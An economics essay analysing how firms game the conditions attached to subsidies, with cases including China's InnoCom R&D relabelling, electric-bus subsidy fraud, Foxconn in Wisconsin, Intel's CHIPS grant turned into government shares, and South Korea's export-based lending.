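Suppose a company has sales of 300 million yuan, a taxable profit of 20 million and research spending of 6 million, or 2% of sales. Certification would cut its tax from 5 million to 3 million a year, but the company would first have to raise research spending to 9 million. Any smaller increase would bring no tax saving. Spending the extra 3 million to save 2 million makes sense only if the added research is worth at least 1 million to the company. An otherwise identical company that already spends 8.7 million on research would need only 300,000 yuan more to get the same saving.

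The first company can also reach the threshold by reporting as research 3 million yuan that it already spends on managers' salaries and business travel. Or it can combine the two methods, spending a little more on research and relabelling other expenses to cover the rest.

The tax returns contain strong evidence that firms aimed for the thresholds. Chen and colleagues counted firms at each level of research spending and found spikes at exactly 3%, 4% and 6%, each only among companies of the size to which that threshold applied. Before the reform, the only spike was at 5%. Large foreign-owned companies showed no clustering while they had their own low tax rates, but they began to cluster at 3% too after losing those rates in 2008.

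The researchers used a bunching estimator to measure the size of the response. They drew a smooth curve through the parts of the distribution that the programme should not affect and compared it with the actual numbers near each threshold. They estimated that, in the affected range, large firms reported 25% more research in 2011, medium-sized firms 17% more and small firms 10% more.

An accounting rule made it possible to see how much of this was relabelling. Chinese companies report R&D as part of their administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, travel and equipment. Their other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the threshold, which suggests that companies had relabelled some of them as R&D. If the companies had expanded their research instead, these expenses should have been similar to those of companies just below the threshold. For large firms the drop equalled 0.8%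 of sales, about a quarter of the 3% they needed to report as R&D. Smaller firms had bigger drops at their own thresholds, and no size group's expenses dropped at another group's threshold.

The drop alone doesn't measure relabelling, because the companies that choose to cross the line differ from those that don't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm decides whether to seek certification, how much to invest and how much to relabel. They fitted it to the large firms, which account for more than 80% of all R&D. On average, 24.2% of the research these firms reported was relabelled. If the invented company followed that average, about 2.2 million of its 9 million yuan would be relabelled, and its real research would have grown from 6 million to 6.8 million.

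The relabelled share varies widely around the average, from 4.3% for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3% for one at the ninetieth, according to the model. Firms with few promising projects relabelled more, as the compliance condition predicts, since real research was expensive for them (a high c). But the condition treats compliance as all or nothing, while most of these firms did some real research and some relabelling. Chen and colleagues explain this mix by the cost of relabelling, which in their model is small for a slight exaggeration and rises quickly for larger ones.

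Some of the drop in administrative expenses may be legitimate. A tax break gives companies a reason to count research they had overlooked, and a firm might actually move money out of administration. The researchers reran the model assuming that a quarter of the drop was legitimate, and their other estimates hardly changed. A larger legitimate share would lower the 24.2% estimate.

The programme also raised true research spending, by 16.4% at the typical firm that responded, and the model implies that doubling such spending raises productivity by 9%. If research benefits only the company that does it, the programme still leaves society slightly worse off, by 0.14% in the model's welfare measure, almost entirely because relabelling and paperwork are pure waste. The programme breaks even if each firm's productivity would rise by 6.9% when all firms that do research double it. Other studies estimate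 that spillover at around 20%.

### Why a crude threshold can beat a smooth credit

Economists usually dislike notches and prefer subsidies that pay a little for every extra unit of research. Chen and colleagues used their model to compare InnoCom with a credit like the American one, which pays 20% of research spending above a base. They set the base at what the firm would have spent anyway, and measured cost as the tax revenue lost per unit of real research gained.

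| Policy | Revenue lost relative to real research gained |
|---|---|
| InnoCom's 3% threshold | 2.5 |
| Tax credit, no relabelling | 0.15 |
| Tax credit, 24% of reported research relabelled | 4.13 |

The credit is far cheaper when firms are honest, because it pays only for research above the base and, after tax, costs the government 15 fen for each extra yuan. Relabelling removes that advantage. In the formula behind these figures, a cost of 4.13 yuan per extra yuan of real research corresponds to a firm that raises its real research from 100 million yuan to about 101.2 million but reports 133.2 million, so the government pays about 5 million yuan for 1.2 million of extra research.

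The notch does better in that case because the government has fewer firms to monitor. Any company can claim a tax credit, so auditors have to spread their time over all of them. InnoCom makes firms apply and then audits those that do, which raises both p and the cost of faking research convincingly. According to the model, the two policies cost the same when firms relabel 13.85% of reported research under the credit, and the credit is better below that share.

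The evidence for this result is weaker than the evidence that relabelling happened. Chen and colleagues did not observe Chinese firms under an American-style credit, so they had to assume how much easier relabelling would become without InnoCom's audits. The result supports measuring relabelling before choosing a credit, but it is a poor reason to add thresholds where auditing is already good.

The results also depend on where the government sets the threshold and how large the tax cut is. Setting the threshold for large firms at 6% and their preferential tax rate at 17% would produce about as much extra research as the existing design and cost less, because only firms with good projects would find the threshold worth reaching. Lowering the threshold from 3% to 2% would draw in firms whose average cost of expanding research was almost twice as high. A bigger tax cut produces more research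 but also more relabelling. With the threshold at 6%, cutting the preferential rate from 21% to 10% raises the relabelled share by almost ten percentage points.

### Electric buses that nobody had finished

Companies that relabelled their spending had at least spent the money, but some Chinese electric-vehicle makers claimed subsidies for vehicles that did not exist. Between 2009 and the end of 2015, China's central government paid 33.44 billion yuan to support sales of "new-energy vehicles", which include battery-electric and plug-in hybrid models.

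The payments were large and jumped at certain thresholds. The Chinese government's table of rates for 2016, *2016年新能源汽车推广应用补助标准* (2015), gave 25,000 yuan for an electric car with a range of 149 km and 45,000 yuan for one with a range of 150 km. A standard electric bus of 10 to 12 metres could earn up to 500,000 yuan. A bus of exactly 8 metres got half the standard amount and a slightly longer one got 80%, so at the top rate, adding a centimetre to an 8-metre bus raised its subsidy from 250,000 to 400,000 yuan.

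In early 2016 the Chinese government began inspecting 90 manufacturers and 401,000 vehicles. In September it named five bus makers that had committed fraud. They had collected 1.01 billion yuan in 2015 and claimed to have sold 3,547 vehicles that were unfinished or unsold, according to China Daily's *Top 10 game-changing auto industry events in 2016* (2017). The worst offender was Gemsea, a Suzhou company that used faked documents to collect 261.6 million yuan for 1,131 vehicles. Gardner Web's *China sanctions 5 electric bus makers for falsifying sales* reports that Gemsea made 25 electric vehicles in the first half of 2015, then claimed nearly 3,000 for December, a month before the subsidy was due to fall.

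Other makers sold real vehicles that did not qualify, and inspectors found vehicles standing idle after the subsidy had arrived. Local officials later found subsidised data centres standing idle too. Fortune China's *中国处罚电动汽车制造商,新能源汽车发展或受影响* (2016) covers two companies in Chongqing that fitted smaller batteries than they advertised. Lifan claimed about 114 million yuan in subsidies for 2,395 cars that did not meet the conditions, and Hengtong had 1,176 such vehicles.

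Gemsea lost its production licence and had to return everything it had received the previous year. The other four bus makers had to repay the money and pay a fine of 50% of the subsidy (IndustryWeek, *Phantom Sales, Faked Papers Found in China Auto Subsidy Probe*, 2016). Hengtong paid a fine of about 62 million yuan, and it and Lifan both lost their right to advance payments for 2016.

Nobody knows the full extent of the fraud. *Beijing Recovers 2.3 Billion Yuan Amid Crackdown on Green-Car Subsidy Fraud* (Pan, 2017) gives an estimate of 10 billion yuan, almost 30% of what the government had paid. *Alternative energy vehicle companies cheated subsidies for a total of RMB 1.67b* (Wang, 2017) reports that a state audit that June found 1.67 billion. The two figures must cover different cases, since the finance ministry had already recovered 2.3 billion by March.

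If the 10 billion estimate is right, the ministry had recovered 23% of the stolen money. Using that share as the detection rate in the compliance condition gives a rough test of the penalties. With repayment of the subsidy plus a fine of half its value, the expected penalty is 0.23 × 1.5, or about 35% of the subsidy. Gemsea received around 231,000 yuan per vehicle. With a subsidy of that size, a maker that expected to lose more than about 80,000 yuan on each real bus before the subsidy would have done better to forge the papers, provided forging cost almost nothing. In 2015 the companies had little reason to expect an investigation of this size, so they probably expected an even smaller penalty.

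### Patents written for the subsidy

Chinese local governments also paid for patents. Many covered the filing fees, and some added a reward when the patent office granted the patent. An examiner has to accept each patent, but the examiner judges whether the invention is new, not whether it is worth anything. An applicant can also divide one invention into five narrow patents. This breaks no rule, so p is zero and a fine is useless, as with the pump maker's temporary workers.

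In *Patent statistics*, Dang and Motohashi (2015) compared the patents and accounts of large and medium-sized Chinese industrial firms and estimated that subsidy programmes had raised the number of patents by more than 30%. The patent count still reflected innovation to some extent, since firms that spent more on research patented more, but government payments for patents had made it a worse measure. In 2021 China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by that June and to phase out subsidies for granted patents by 2025.

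Howell weighted patents by later citations when she studied American energy grants, partly because a company can file more patents at will but has much less control over how often outsiders cite them. However, citations take years to accumulate, so they are more useful for judging a programme afterwards than for deciding whom to pay.

### Why some conditions hold better than others

China's government wanted electric vehicles to replace petrol and diesel ones, but in 2015 it paid subsidies based on documents that claimed a sale. After the scandal, it tied payment more closely to the goal. According to DieselNet, owners of commercial vehicles had to show 30,000 km of driving before they received the subsidy. This also made gaming the measure more expensive. An owner could still drive an empty van in circles, but at, say, one yuan per kilometre that would cost 30,000 yuan, while forging a sales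 document cost almost nothing.

The mileage rule seems to have helped. A later audit by the industry ministry found improper claims of 864.9 million yuan for 21,725 ineligible vehicles sold from 2016 to 2020 (Profit, *Chery and BYD linked to $53 million in China's $121 million EV subsidy audit*). That is less than a tenth of the 10 billion yuan estimated for the earlier years, though the comparison is loose because the audit was an initial review and subsidies per vehicle had fallen. The rule may also make honest companies wait a long time for their money.

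Other changes created new notches. From 2018 a car needed a range of 150 km to qualify, up from 100 km, and the payment depended on how much energy its battery stored per kilogram. Under the steps listed in Huanqiu's *补贴收紧/门槛提高 新能源车财政补贴新政发布* (2018), a battery storing 119 watt-hours per kilogram earned 60% of the basic amount, while one storing 120 earned all of it. The new targets rewarded better technology than the old ones did, but they gave engineers a strong reason to put energy density ahead of anything the formula left out.

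The InnoCom tax returns offer a test of whether independent records deter cheating. The programme measures research divided by sales, so a company could cheat by inflating its research or hiding some of its sales. Chen and colleagues found clear signs of inflated research and none of hidden sales. One explanation is that China's value-added tax system gives the tax authority records of invoices between companies, so a false sales figure would conflict with other firms' paperwork. No such outside records exist for how a company labels its managers' salaries. But managers' superiors also judged them by sales, which gave them another reason to report high figures, so the invoice records may not be the full explanation.

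Third-party records don't protect a programme if the third party gains from false ones. A bus company that receives a cheap vehicle may sign for a delivery that hasn't happened. KfW's loans for energy-efficient buildings were better designed, because experts certified the building before the bank wrote off any debt. This still depends on the expert having more to lose by certifying falsely than the owner can offer.

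Penalties are hardest to enforce when the government needs the companies it would have to punish. China lost little by revoking the licence of Gemsea, a small bus maker, but Chery and BYD are among the country's biggest carmakers. The industry ministry's audit found that they had improperly claimed a combined $53 million, and its documents set out no penalties, according to The Standard's *China's Chery, BYD may have to repay subsidies after audit finds irregularities*. The government had previously said that carmakers would have to repay subsidies for vehicles that missed the mileage requirement. If they only have to repay the subsidies, F is zero, and repayment deters cheating only when detection is likely.

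The crackdown also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. The government stopped paying subsidies to electric-vehicle makers in 2016 while it investigated, although at least one large manufacturer, Anhui Jianghuai, would have made a loss without them. New-energy vehicle sales in January 2017 were 74% lower than a year earlier, at 5,682. Pan attributes the fall to confusion over the new rules, but buyers may also have bought earlier because the subsidy dropped by 20% at the start of the year. Companies know that a ministry that has seen a market shrink that much will probably hesitate to investigate the whole industry again.

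A penalty is also only as good as the agency's judgement. Suppose inspectors wrongly accuse an honest firm with probability q. The honest firm now expects to lose q(S + F), and the compliance condition becomes

c ≤ (p − q)(S + F) + g.

Deterrence depends on how much more often the agency punishes cheats than honest firms. With the earlier numbers, a fine of 50 and a 10% chance of falsely accusing an honest firm, the agency has to catch 47% of fakes, compared with 37% if it made no false accusations. Raising the fine to 200 lowers the required rate to 28%. But it also cuts the honest firm's expected gain from 25 to 10, so a few more false accusations would make the firm leave the programme.

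InnoCom's auditors struggled with this kind of judgement. The 2008 reform moved certification from local science officials to the national science ministry, the finance ministry and the tax authority, acting jointly. Even so, Chen and colleagues estimate that almost a quarter of the research spending large firms reported in the following years was other spending relabelled as research. An auditor can confirm from the accounts that a company paid an engineer's salary, but needs to understand the work to decide whether the engineer spent the year on research.

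## Paying in stages, taking money back and taking shares

An agency that catches a firm missing its targets still has to decide whether to stop paying. The agency is often better off continuing to pay, and a firm that knows this has less reason to fear getting caught.

### Why the threat to stop is often empty

The Hungarian economist János Kornai described this problem in *Economics of Shortage* (1980). State-owned firms in socialist economies could lose money year after year and stay open because governments covered the losses with subsidies, tax relief and easy loans. Managers expected a rescue, so they bought materials and hired workers without much regard to cost. Kornai called this a soft budget constraint.

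Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a funder can end up rescuing bad projects even when it cares only about value for money. Governments sometimes also rescue firms to protect jobs or political friends. Suppose a project is worth 50 to the public and will cost it 100. The firm says it will cost 60, and the agency learns the truth only after spending the 60. Finishing then costs another 40 and produces something worth 50, while stopping produces nothing, so the agency pays the 40 and ends up 50 worse off than if it had never started. A firm that can foresee this will apply with a project it knows to be bad.

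| Already spent | Cost to finish | Gain from finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −50 |
| 20 | 80 | −30 |
| 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 40 | 10 |
| 80 | 20 | 30 |

The firm will believe the agency's threat to stop paying only while the agency has spent less than 50, because after that point the agency would hurt itself by carrying out the threat.

An agency that funds many projects might stop one anyway as a warning to the rest. Giving up a gain of 10 makes sense if it deters even one future project that would lose 50. But the agency would be giving up a visible gain today to prevent a loss that nobody would ever see, and that might have come under a different government.

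Dewatripont and Maskin found that splitting the finance among lenders can make the threat to stop funding believable. In their model, a small lender that runs out of money must bring in another to finish the project. The original lender then keeps only part of the benefit of supervising the firm carefully, so it supervises less, and the finished project is worth less. If the project's value falls from 50 to 35, nobody will spend 40 to complete it, and firms with bad projects stop applying. But good projects that take a long time to pay off can lose their funding too.

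### What stages, clawbacks and private money change

A milestone payment helps if the milestone comes early enough. If the agency pays 20 for a pilot line and the pilot reveals the true cost, it can stop with a loss of 20. If the milestone came after the agency had paid 60, it would reveal the same thing too late to matter. The milestone also has to help distinguish a good project from a bad one, which buying land and pouring foundations don't do, because a firm can do them as easily for either.

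The agency can go further and pay only on completion. The firm then carries the risk of overruns. Once the factory is built, the government has what it wanted and may look for reasons to pay less, so a firm will build first only if it trusts the contract.

Waiting for the money is expensive for a firm short of cash. If it has to borrow 60 for three years at 12% a year, it pays about 24 in interest. A government that borrows at 4% saves only about 7.5 by paying three years later. Many of the small firms that respond most to grants could not borrow the 60 at all.

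Clawbacks let the firm have the money at the start, but they are hard to enforce once the firm has spent it. Suppose a company receives 60 and opens a plant that does somewhat less than promised but is worth 45 to the region. Demanding the whole 60 would bankrupt the company. The agency might recover 15 from the sale of the machines, and the region would lose the 45. The agency is more likely to enforce a proportional clawback, which takes back 10% of the grant if the firm falls 10% short, because the plant would survive. Clawbacks also cost firms that keep every promise, because lenders have to treat the grant as a possible debt. If the agency asks for a bank guarantee on the 60 and the bank charges 2%, the firm pays 1.2 a year.

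Requiring matched private money works mostly at the beginning. If investors must cover half of the 100 and expect to earn only 15, they refuse, and the project never starts. The requirement does much less once work is under way, because if the investors leave after 60 has been spent, the government can still gain 10 by paying the remaining 40 itself. Matching also excludes firms that cannot find investors, and the energy grants Howell studied, which required no matching, seem to have mattered most for those firms.

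### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In July 2017 Foxconn, the Taiwanese company best known for assembling iPhones, announced a $10 billion factory in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, that would make large display panels and create up to 13,000 jobs. The state's contract offered up to $2.85 billion in tax credits, with up to $1.5 billion tied to wages and up to $1.35 billion tied to investment. The credits were refundable, so the state would pay cash for any amount that exceeded the company's tax bill.

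Wisconsin tied its payments to Foxconn to results. Each year the state would count the qualifying jobs, and Foxconn would get no job credits if it missed that year's minimum. It missed the minimum of 260 for 2018, and for 2019 the state counted 281 jobs against a minimum of 520. Josh Dzieza reported in The Verge in 2020 that the company had hired people late in 2019 who had little to do, and that many lost their jobs soon after the count. In October 2020 the state refused the credits, partly because of the shortfall and partly because Foxconn was no longer building the factory specified in the contract.

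The two sides signed a new agreement in April 2021, in which Foxconn promised $672 million of investment and 1,454 jobs in return for at most $80 million in credits. The maximum credit per promised job fell from about $219,000 to about $55,000. Foxconn's maximum reward was thus cut by a larger proportion than its promised jobs, even though renegotiation after a failure is often a sign of a soft budget constraint. The state could be firm because it had not yet paid any of the credits.

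Local governments had no such protection. Mount Pleasant and Racine County borrowed money to buy land, including people's homes, and to lay water and sewer pipes before the factory existed. The state also rebuilt roads. Dzieza estimated that state and local governments had spent $400 million or more by late 2020, largely on land and infrastructure that Foxconn would probably never need.

The local contract did contain one useful safeguard, which required Foxconn to pay property tax from 2023 as though its site were worth at least $1.4 billion, whatever it built there. This works better than an ordinary clawback because the village collects a yearly tax instead of having to demand a huge sum at once, but it still relies on the company staying solvent and continuing to pay. Much of the land and piping proved useful after all when Microsoft later bought large parts of the site for AI data centres,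 though Mount Pleasant was lucky that these need the same things as a display factory.

### The conditions in the CHIPS Act

Wisconsin paid for jobs and investment, but the CHIPS and Science Act required much more of the firms it funded. Congress passed the act in 2022 to bring chip production back to the United States. It provided $39 billion for factories, $11 billion for research and a 25% tax credit for investment in chip plants.

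To qualify for a factory grant, a company needed an incentive offer from a state or local government and had to show that it could finance and run the plant. It also had to commit to investing in workers and the community, arrange training with local colleges or similar bodies, and plan how it would recruit disadvantaged people. Construction workers had to receive the area's prevailing wages. The Department of Commerce, which ran the programme, also asked for a childcare plan from anyone seeking more than $150 million.

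Commerce released the money as each company reached agreed construction and production milestones. The Act also required Commerce to set start and finish dates for each project and to recover more of the grant the longer a project ran late, although it could excuse delays outside the company's control.

Recipients could not materially expand chipmaking in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea for ten years. In a 2023 rule, Commerce limited expansion to 5% of capacity at existing advanced plants and 10% at existing plants that make older kinds of chips. A company that broke this condition or shared sensitive technology with certain foreign entities risked losing the whole award.

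Companies with awards above $150 million also had to share unexpected profits. If a project's cash flow exceeded an agreed threshold, the company would pay the government part of the excess, up to a total of 75% of its grant. A company with a $1 billion award could owe up to $750 million if its plant did extremely well, and nothing if it only met its forecast. This let the government recover some money from firms that had exaggerated their need, which is hard to detect when they apply.

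The journalist Ezra Klein complained in the New York Times in 2023 that the programme was trying to do too many things at once, a habit he called "everything-bagel liberalism". He argued that each addition sounds reasonable, but together they can make it harder to build anything. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, replied that childcare would help get factories built, because the industry could not find enough workers without bringing more women into construction and manufacturing.

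There is some evidence for each of them. TSMC, Samsung, Intel, Micron and SK Hynix, the leading makers of advanced processors and memory, all accepted awards, so the conditions did not drive away the firms that mattered most. But the awards were large enough to justify a lot of paperwork, and the paperwork took time. Intel, the largest American recipient, signed its funding agreement in November 2024, more than two years after the Act passed. That was still faster than the four to five years Schmitz found for Europe's important projects. Commerce removed the workforce conditions nine months after Intel signed, so it is probably too late to learn whether they would have helped Intel hire.

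### Intel's grant becomes shares

Intel's 2024 agreement promised it up to $7.865 billion for factories. By August 2025 it had received about $2.2 billion, and the rest depended on milestones. Intel was short of money, and the Trump administration wanted something in return for paying.

The bargaining took less than three weeks. On 7 August President Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his ties to China. They met on 11 August, after which Trump praised him, and a week later the Commerce Department proposed exchanging the funding for stock. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) quotes Intel's notes of a call in which a Commerce lawyer, David Shapiro, warned the company against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". According to a summary sent to the directors, Shapiro accepted that Intel could refuse but said that refusal would have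 consequences he could not predict. The board's minutes describe the economic terms as unattractive, but the board approved the deal on 22 August.

According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of that date, a notice to investors required by US law, the government would pay $8.87 billion and Commerce would get up to 433 million shares in exchange, about 10% of the company, at an average of roughly $20.50 each. The money consisted of $5.695 billion not yet paid from the factory grant and up to $3.17 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the US government. Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion and said the United States had paid nothing for them, which is true only in the sense that the government had already promised the money.

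A second *Form 8-K* (2025), covering the closing on 27 August, lists what happened to the earlier obligations.

| Obligation in Intel's 2024 agreement | After the conversion |
|---|---|
| Reach project milestones before payment | Dropped; Intel certified at least $7.865 billion of eligible spending |
| Share project cash flow above agreed thresholds | Dropped |
| Meet workforce requirements | Dropped, except where other law imposes them |
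| Spend none of the award on dividends or share buybacks | Kept |
| Limit expansion in China and certain other countries | Kept |
| Limit joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities | Kept |
| Sell control to no prohibited buyer | Kept |

The remaining terms are all prohibitions. Payment no longer depends on progress on the factories. Instead, Intel had to certify that it had already spent at least as much as the grant. Intel (2025) described its American expansion as worth more than $100 billion, so the spending it had to certify could be less than 8% of the total. According to Intel's filing, a breach of the remaining rules could still lead to repayment of some or all of the award, so Notebookcheck slightly overstated the change when it reported that the government would also remove clawback terms from money it had already paid.

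Dropping milestones for a company in difficulty is close to what Kornai described, but Intel's shareholders gave up a tenth of the company in return, whereas the managers of a socialist steelworks gave up nothing for their rescue. A rescue is less tempting to rely on when the owners lose something by it. However, Commerce handed over 72% of the factory grant in a single day, and after that it could withhold only the Secure Enclave money from Intel under the deal.

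The agreement adds one incentive to keep making chips. If Intel's stake in its foundry, the business that manufactures chips, falls below 51% within five years, the Commerce Department may buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each. That would cost the other shareholders about $4.8 billion at a market price of $40, $1.2 billion at $25, and nothing at $20 or less. The penalty is smallest when Intel is doing badly, which is when it would be most likely to sell the foundry.

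Intel set aside 159 million shares for the government, which it releases as it receives Secure Enclave payments. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel*, reports that Intel released about 24 million of them in the nine months to 26 September 2026, worth around $480 million at $20 a share. If any shares are left when the programme ends, Commerce gets half of them without paying, whatever the reason the payments weren't made. The government can therefore gain stock by failing to pay, although it would lose the work it wanted.

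An Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, sued in March 2026. He argues that the directors gave up a valuable stake in exchange for money Intel had already won, and that Commerce had no authority to demand the stake. Intel's lawyers say the board negotiated and obtained better terms, including immediate payment. Commerce says the Act gives the secretary discretion over funding agreements. A hearing is set for 10 December 2026.

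Whatever the court decides, other companies have seen a government change the terms of a grant after the recipient had spent billions relying on it. Suppose an applicant thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the government will later demand shares worth as much as the grant. A promise of $100 million is then worth only $80 million to the applicant, and the government has to offer $125 million to match the effect of a $100 million grant that the applicant fully trusts. The Supreme Court's comparison of federal funding to a contract therefore has a practical reason behind it as well as a legal one, because adding terms late makes every later promise more expensive for the government.

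### Letters of intent, and what has become final

The Department of Commerce has since begun asking for shares from the start. In late July 2026 it signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million of research funding, on the condition that it receive a minority, non-controlling stake in each. GlobalFoundries, a large contract chipmaker, would get up to $300 million to use light to connect AI processors. Kepler would get up to $245 million for AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for equipment that joins chips together. Extropic, Thintronics, OBSIDIA and Aeluma would share the remaining $189 million. Unlike Intel in 2025, these companies knew about the shares before they had an award, so they could refuse without losing money they were already counting on.

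Commerce has to examine each company and approve a final award before a letter of intent leads to a grant. As of late November 2026, there was no sign that it had done so for any of the seven. Aeluma (2026) told investors in September that its $30 million still depended on negotiating a definitive agreement. In October, ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Shifts $955M in GlobalFoundries CHIPS Award* described GlobalFoundries' $300 million as money the company was due to receive.

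Commerce has completed other awards, mostly in quantum computing. GlobalFoundries (2026) announced a final agreement on 8 September for up to $375 million over five years, payable on milestones. NIST announced final awards to Atom Computing on 13 November (*Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Atom Computing*, 2026) and to Diraq on 24 November (*Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq*, 2026). According to The Vanguard USA's *Commerce Finalizes $100M CHIPS Award to Atom Computing* (2026), Atom's award began with one of nine letters signed in May, so it took about six months to become final. At that pace, the July group would be final around January 2027.

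| Funding | Maximum | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven companies, AI and computing chips (July) | $874 million | Letters of intent; no final award found |
| GlobalFoundries, quantum | $375 million | Final on 8 September |
| Atom Computing | $100 million | Final on 13 November |
| Diraq | $38 million | Final on 24 November |
| Four companies, power chips and materials (October) | $389 million | Letters of intent when announced |

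The price in shares can be high. GlobalFoundries (2026) reported that it issued 9.9 million shares to the US government in September and recorded a $441 million charge for them. The timing suggests that it issued them in exchange for the quantum award, though it also agreed to give Commerce a stake of about 4% under a separate agreement. If so, GlobalFoundries gave up $441 million in stock for the chance to earn $375 million. It might still accept such terms to gain government goodwill or other contracts, but the award would no longer be much of a subsidy.

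In October Commerce also amended GlobalFoundries' older factory award of up to $1.5 billion, moving as much as $955 million towards parts for data centres and communications. The company raised its planned investment at its existing New York and Vermont sites to $5 billion. Demand for such parts has grown, so this may be a sensible correction, but outsiders would find it very hard to tell a useful change of plan from a relaxation of terms the company could not meet.

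### What the government gains and loses as a shareholder

Equity is attractive because it gives the public a share of the gains. Yozma had to let start-ups buy back its shares cheaply, while Commerce can keep its Intel shares indefinitely. A stake also recovers money from a company that never needed the grant. In the earlier example of a $100 million project and a $10 million grant, the firm that expected to earn $105 million would build without the grant. If Commerce demanded shares worth $5 million in return, the firm would still accept the grant, and taxpayers would get half their money back.

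But the firm that expected $93 million gains only $3 million by taking the grant and building. It would refuse to give up $5 million of shares, and the project would not happen, even though the firm would have built with the grant alone. The firm that still accepts the grant is the one that would have built without it.

A start-up that cannot raise money elsewhere, however, can give up shares and still gain from an award. The one in the earlier example gains at least $500,000 from getting its $1 million idea funded, and can give up a good part of that. So a stake makes most sense in the smaller of the seven July companies, if private investors would not fund them. That may not be true of Aeluma, which had $56 million in cash at the end of June, nearly twice its proposed award.

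Shares give the government less say than one might expect. Commerce has no board seat at Intel and must vote with the board on most matters. It may vote freely on anything that would breach the deal or damage Intel's relationship with the government, so it can use its votes to protect its own position but not to make Intel finish a factory. CNA's *US to award $389 million in R&D funds for power semiconductors* reports that the stakes described in the letters of October 2026 will carry no votes.

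A milestone steers a company more than a passive shareholding does, because it specifies what the company must do and when. An agency can use both, as the quantum award to GlobalFoundries may show. In Intel's case, Commerce gave up the milestones and the profit-sharing formula in exchange for shares. The shares will rise if Intel does well in any of its businesses, including those unrelated to the factories the grant was for.

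Limits on voting do not address the influence that worries Intel, which the US government has as a customer and regulator. It buys Intel's chips, and the Commerce Department decides which advanced chips American companies may export. Shapiro told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. Because the department owns part of Intel, it has a reason to favour Intel over competitors whose exports it also controls, and Intel has a reason to please the department in ways that no contract mentions. Intel warned its shareholders that other governments might also treat it differently, a risk that voting limits do not address either. At the time, 76% of its revenue came from abroad.

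Ownership also affects the government's willingness to enforce the remaining conditions. The direct financial conflict is small. If Commerce took back $5.7 billion from a company in which it held a 10% stake, its shares would lose about $570 million in value, leaving it about $5.1 billion better off. The political conflict is larger, since a president who has boasted about the profit on a shareholding will not want to make the share price fall.

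Taking shares is meant to protect taxpayers, but it also makes a bad project harder to abandon, which softens the budget constraint a little further. Suppose the government's shares will be worth 8 if the project in the first table succeeds and nothing if it stops. Finishing is then worth 58 instead of 50, so the threat to stop is no longer credible once 42 has been spent.

Senator Todd Young, who drafted the foundation of the CHIPS Act, objected that the law was never intended to give the government a major stake in Intel or any other large company (Nazzaro, 2026, *Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies*). Israel did intend to take stakes when it set up Yozma, and it wrote the buyout terms in advance so that the state would exit. The American deals have no comparable exit terms. Commerce could not sell its Intel shares for the first year, and it has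 no obligation to sell them after that.

The same investment buys less influence over a more valuable company. The $8.9 billion that bought about 10% of Intel would buy around 0.6% of OpenAI at the $1.4 trillion valuation it was reportedly seeking in September 2026. A holding that small would give the government almost no votes, so any influence would have to come from terms in the agreement or from the government's powers as a regulator and customer.

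## Competitions that drop recipients who fall behind

An agency that funds a single firm often has to keep paying, because a half-built project is worth nothing to it. If it funds five firms to do the same thing, it can drop the weakest and give the money it saves to the other four, so its threat to stop paying is much more believable. The agency keeps funding only the firms that rank well on a test they do not control.

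With a ranking, the agency also doesn't need to know what is feasible. Suppose a ministry wants cheaper batteries but doesn't know whether firms can cut costs by 10% or 40% in a year. A fixed target of 30% could be impossible or trivial. If the ministry keeps funding the best three of five firms, each has to beat its rivals however hard the task is, and a rise in the price of lithium hurts them all alike. *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (Lazear and Rosen, 1981) showed that, under simple assumptions, paying workers by rank can produce as much effort as paying them per unit of output.

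### What an extra point is worth

Suppose two firms compete for support worth V. Each firm's score is the points it earns through work plus some luck, and the difference in their luck is equally likely to fall anywhere between −L and L. If a firm has earned d more points than its rival, and d is also between −L and L, its chance of winning is

1/2 + d/(2L).

One more point raises that chance by 1/(2L), so the point is worth V/(2L) to the firm. If the support is worth 40 billion won and L is 10, each point is worth 2 billion won. The firm keeps improving as long as the next point costs less than that.

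Vague criteria give luck a larger role. If the firms are unsure what the judges want and L rises to 20, a point is worth only 1 billion won, so both firms do less.

When L is 10, a firm that is 12 points behind has no chance of winning, and one or two more points wouldn't change that. Unless it can gain many more points, it will stop trying, and the leader can then reduce its effort too. When L is 20, the same firm still has a 20% chance. Some uncertainty about the result therefore keeps weaker firms competing, although it reduces the effort of the closest rivals.

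The judges also have to be hard to influence. If a firm can gain a point by spending either 1.5 billion won on research or 500 million on courting the judges, it will court the judges. The competition also needs enough rivals. Two firms have even chances whether both work hard or both take it easy, but taking it easy lowers their costs, so they gain from a tacit agreement to do so. Ten firms would find that harder to arrange. Once only one firm is left, the agency depends on it completely and the original problem returns.

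Even a well-run contest only finds the best of those who entered. If all of them are poor, it still produces a winner.

### Exports as the test in South Korea

Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a 1961 coup and brought the commercial banks under state control, which let his government decide who could borrow and at what interest rate. In the late 1960s, exporters paid about 6% a year on their loans, while ordinary bank loans cost about 25%. A firm with a 100 million won loan saved about 19 million won a year in interest for as long as it kept exporting. The country's exports rose from about $55 million in 1962 to $10 billion in 1977.

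Many poor countries subsidised their industries in those years. The economist Alice Amsden argued in *Asia's Next Giant* (1989) that South Korea differed because its government demanded performance in return, usually exports, an arrangement she called reciprocity. Firms that met their targets got licences to enter new and profitable industries, and the government let some large but badly run firms fail. Shinjin was a bigger carmaker than Hyundai in the 1960s, but it got into trouble in the 1970s, and the state bank that had taken over its stake passed the business to Daewoo. This was looser than a formal tournament, since officials published no scoring rules, but the company that fell behind did lose its place to a rival.

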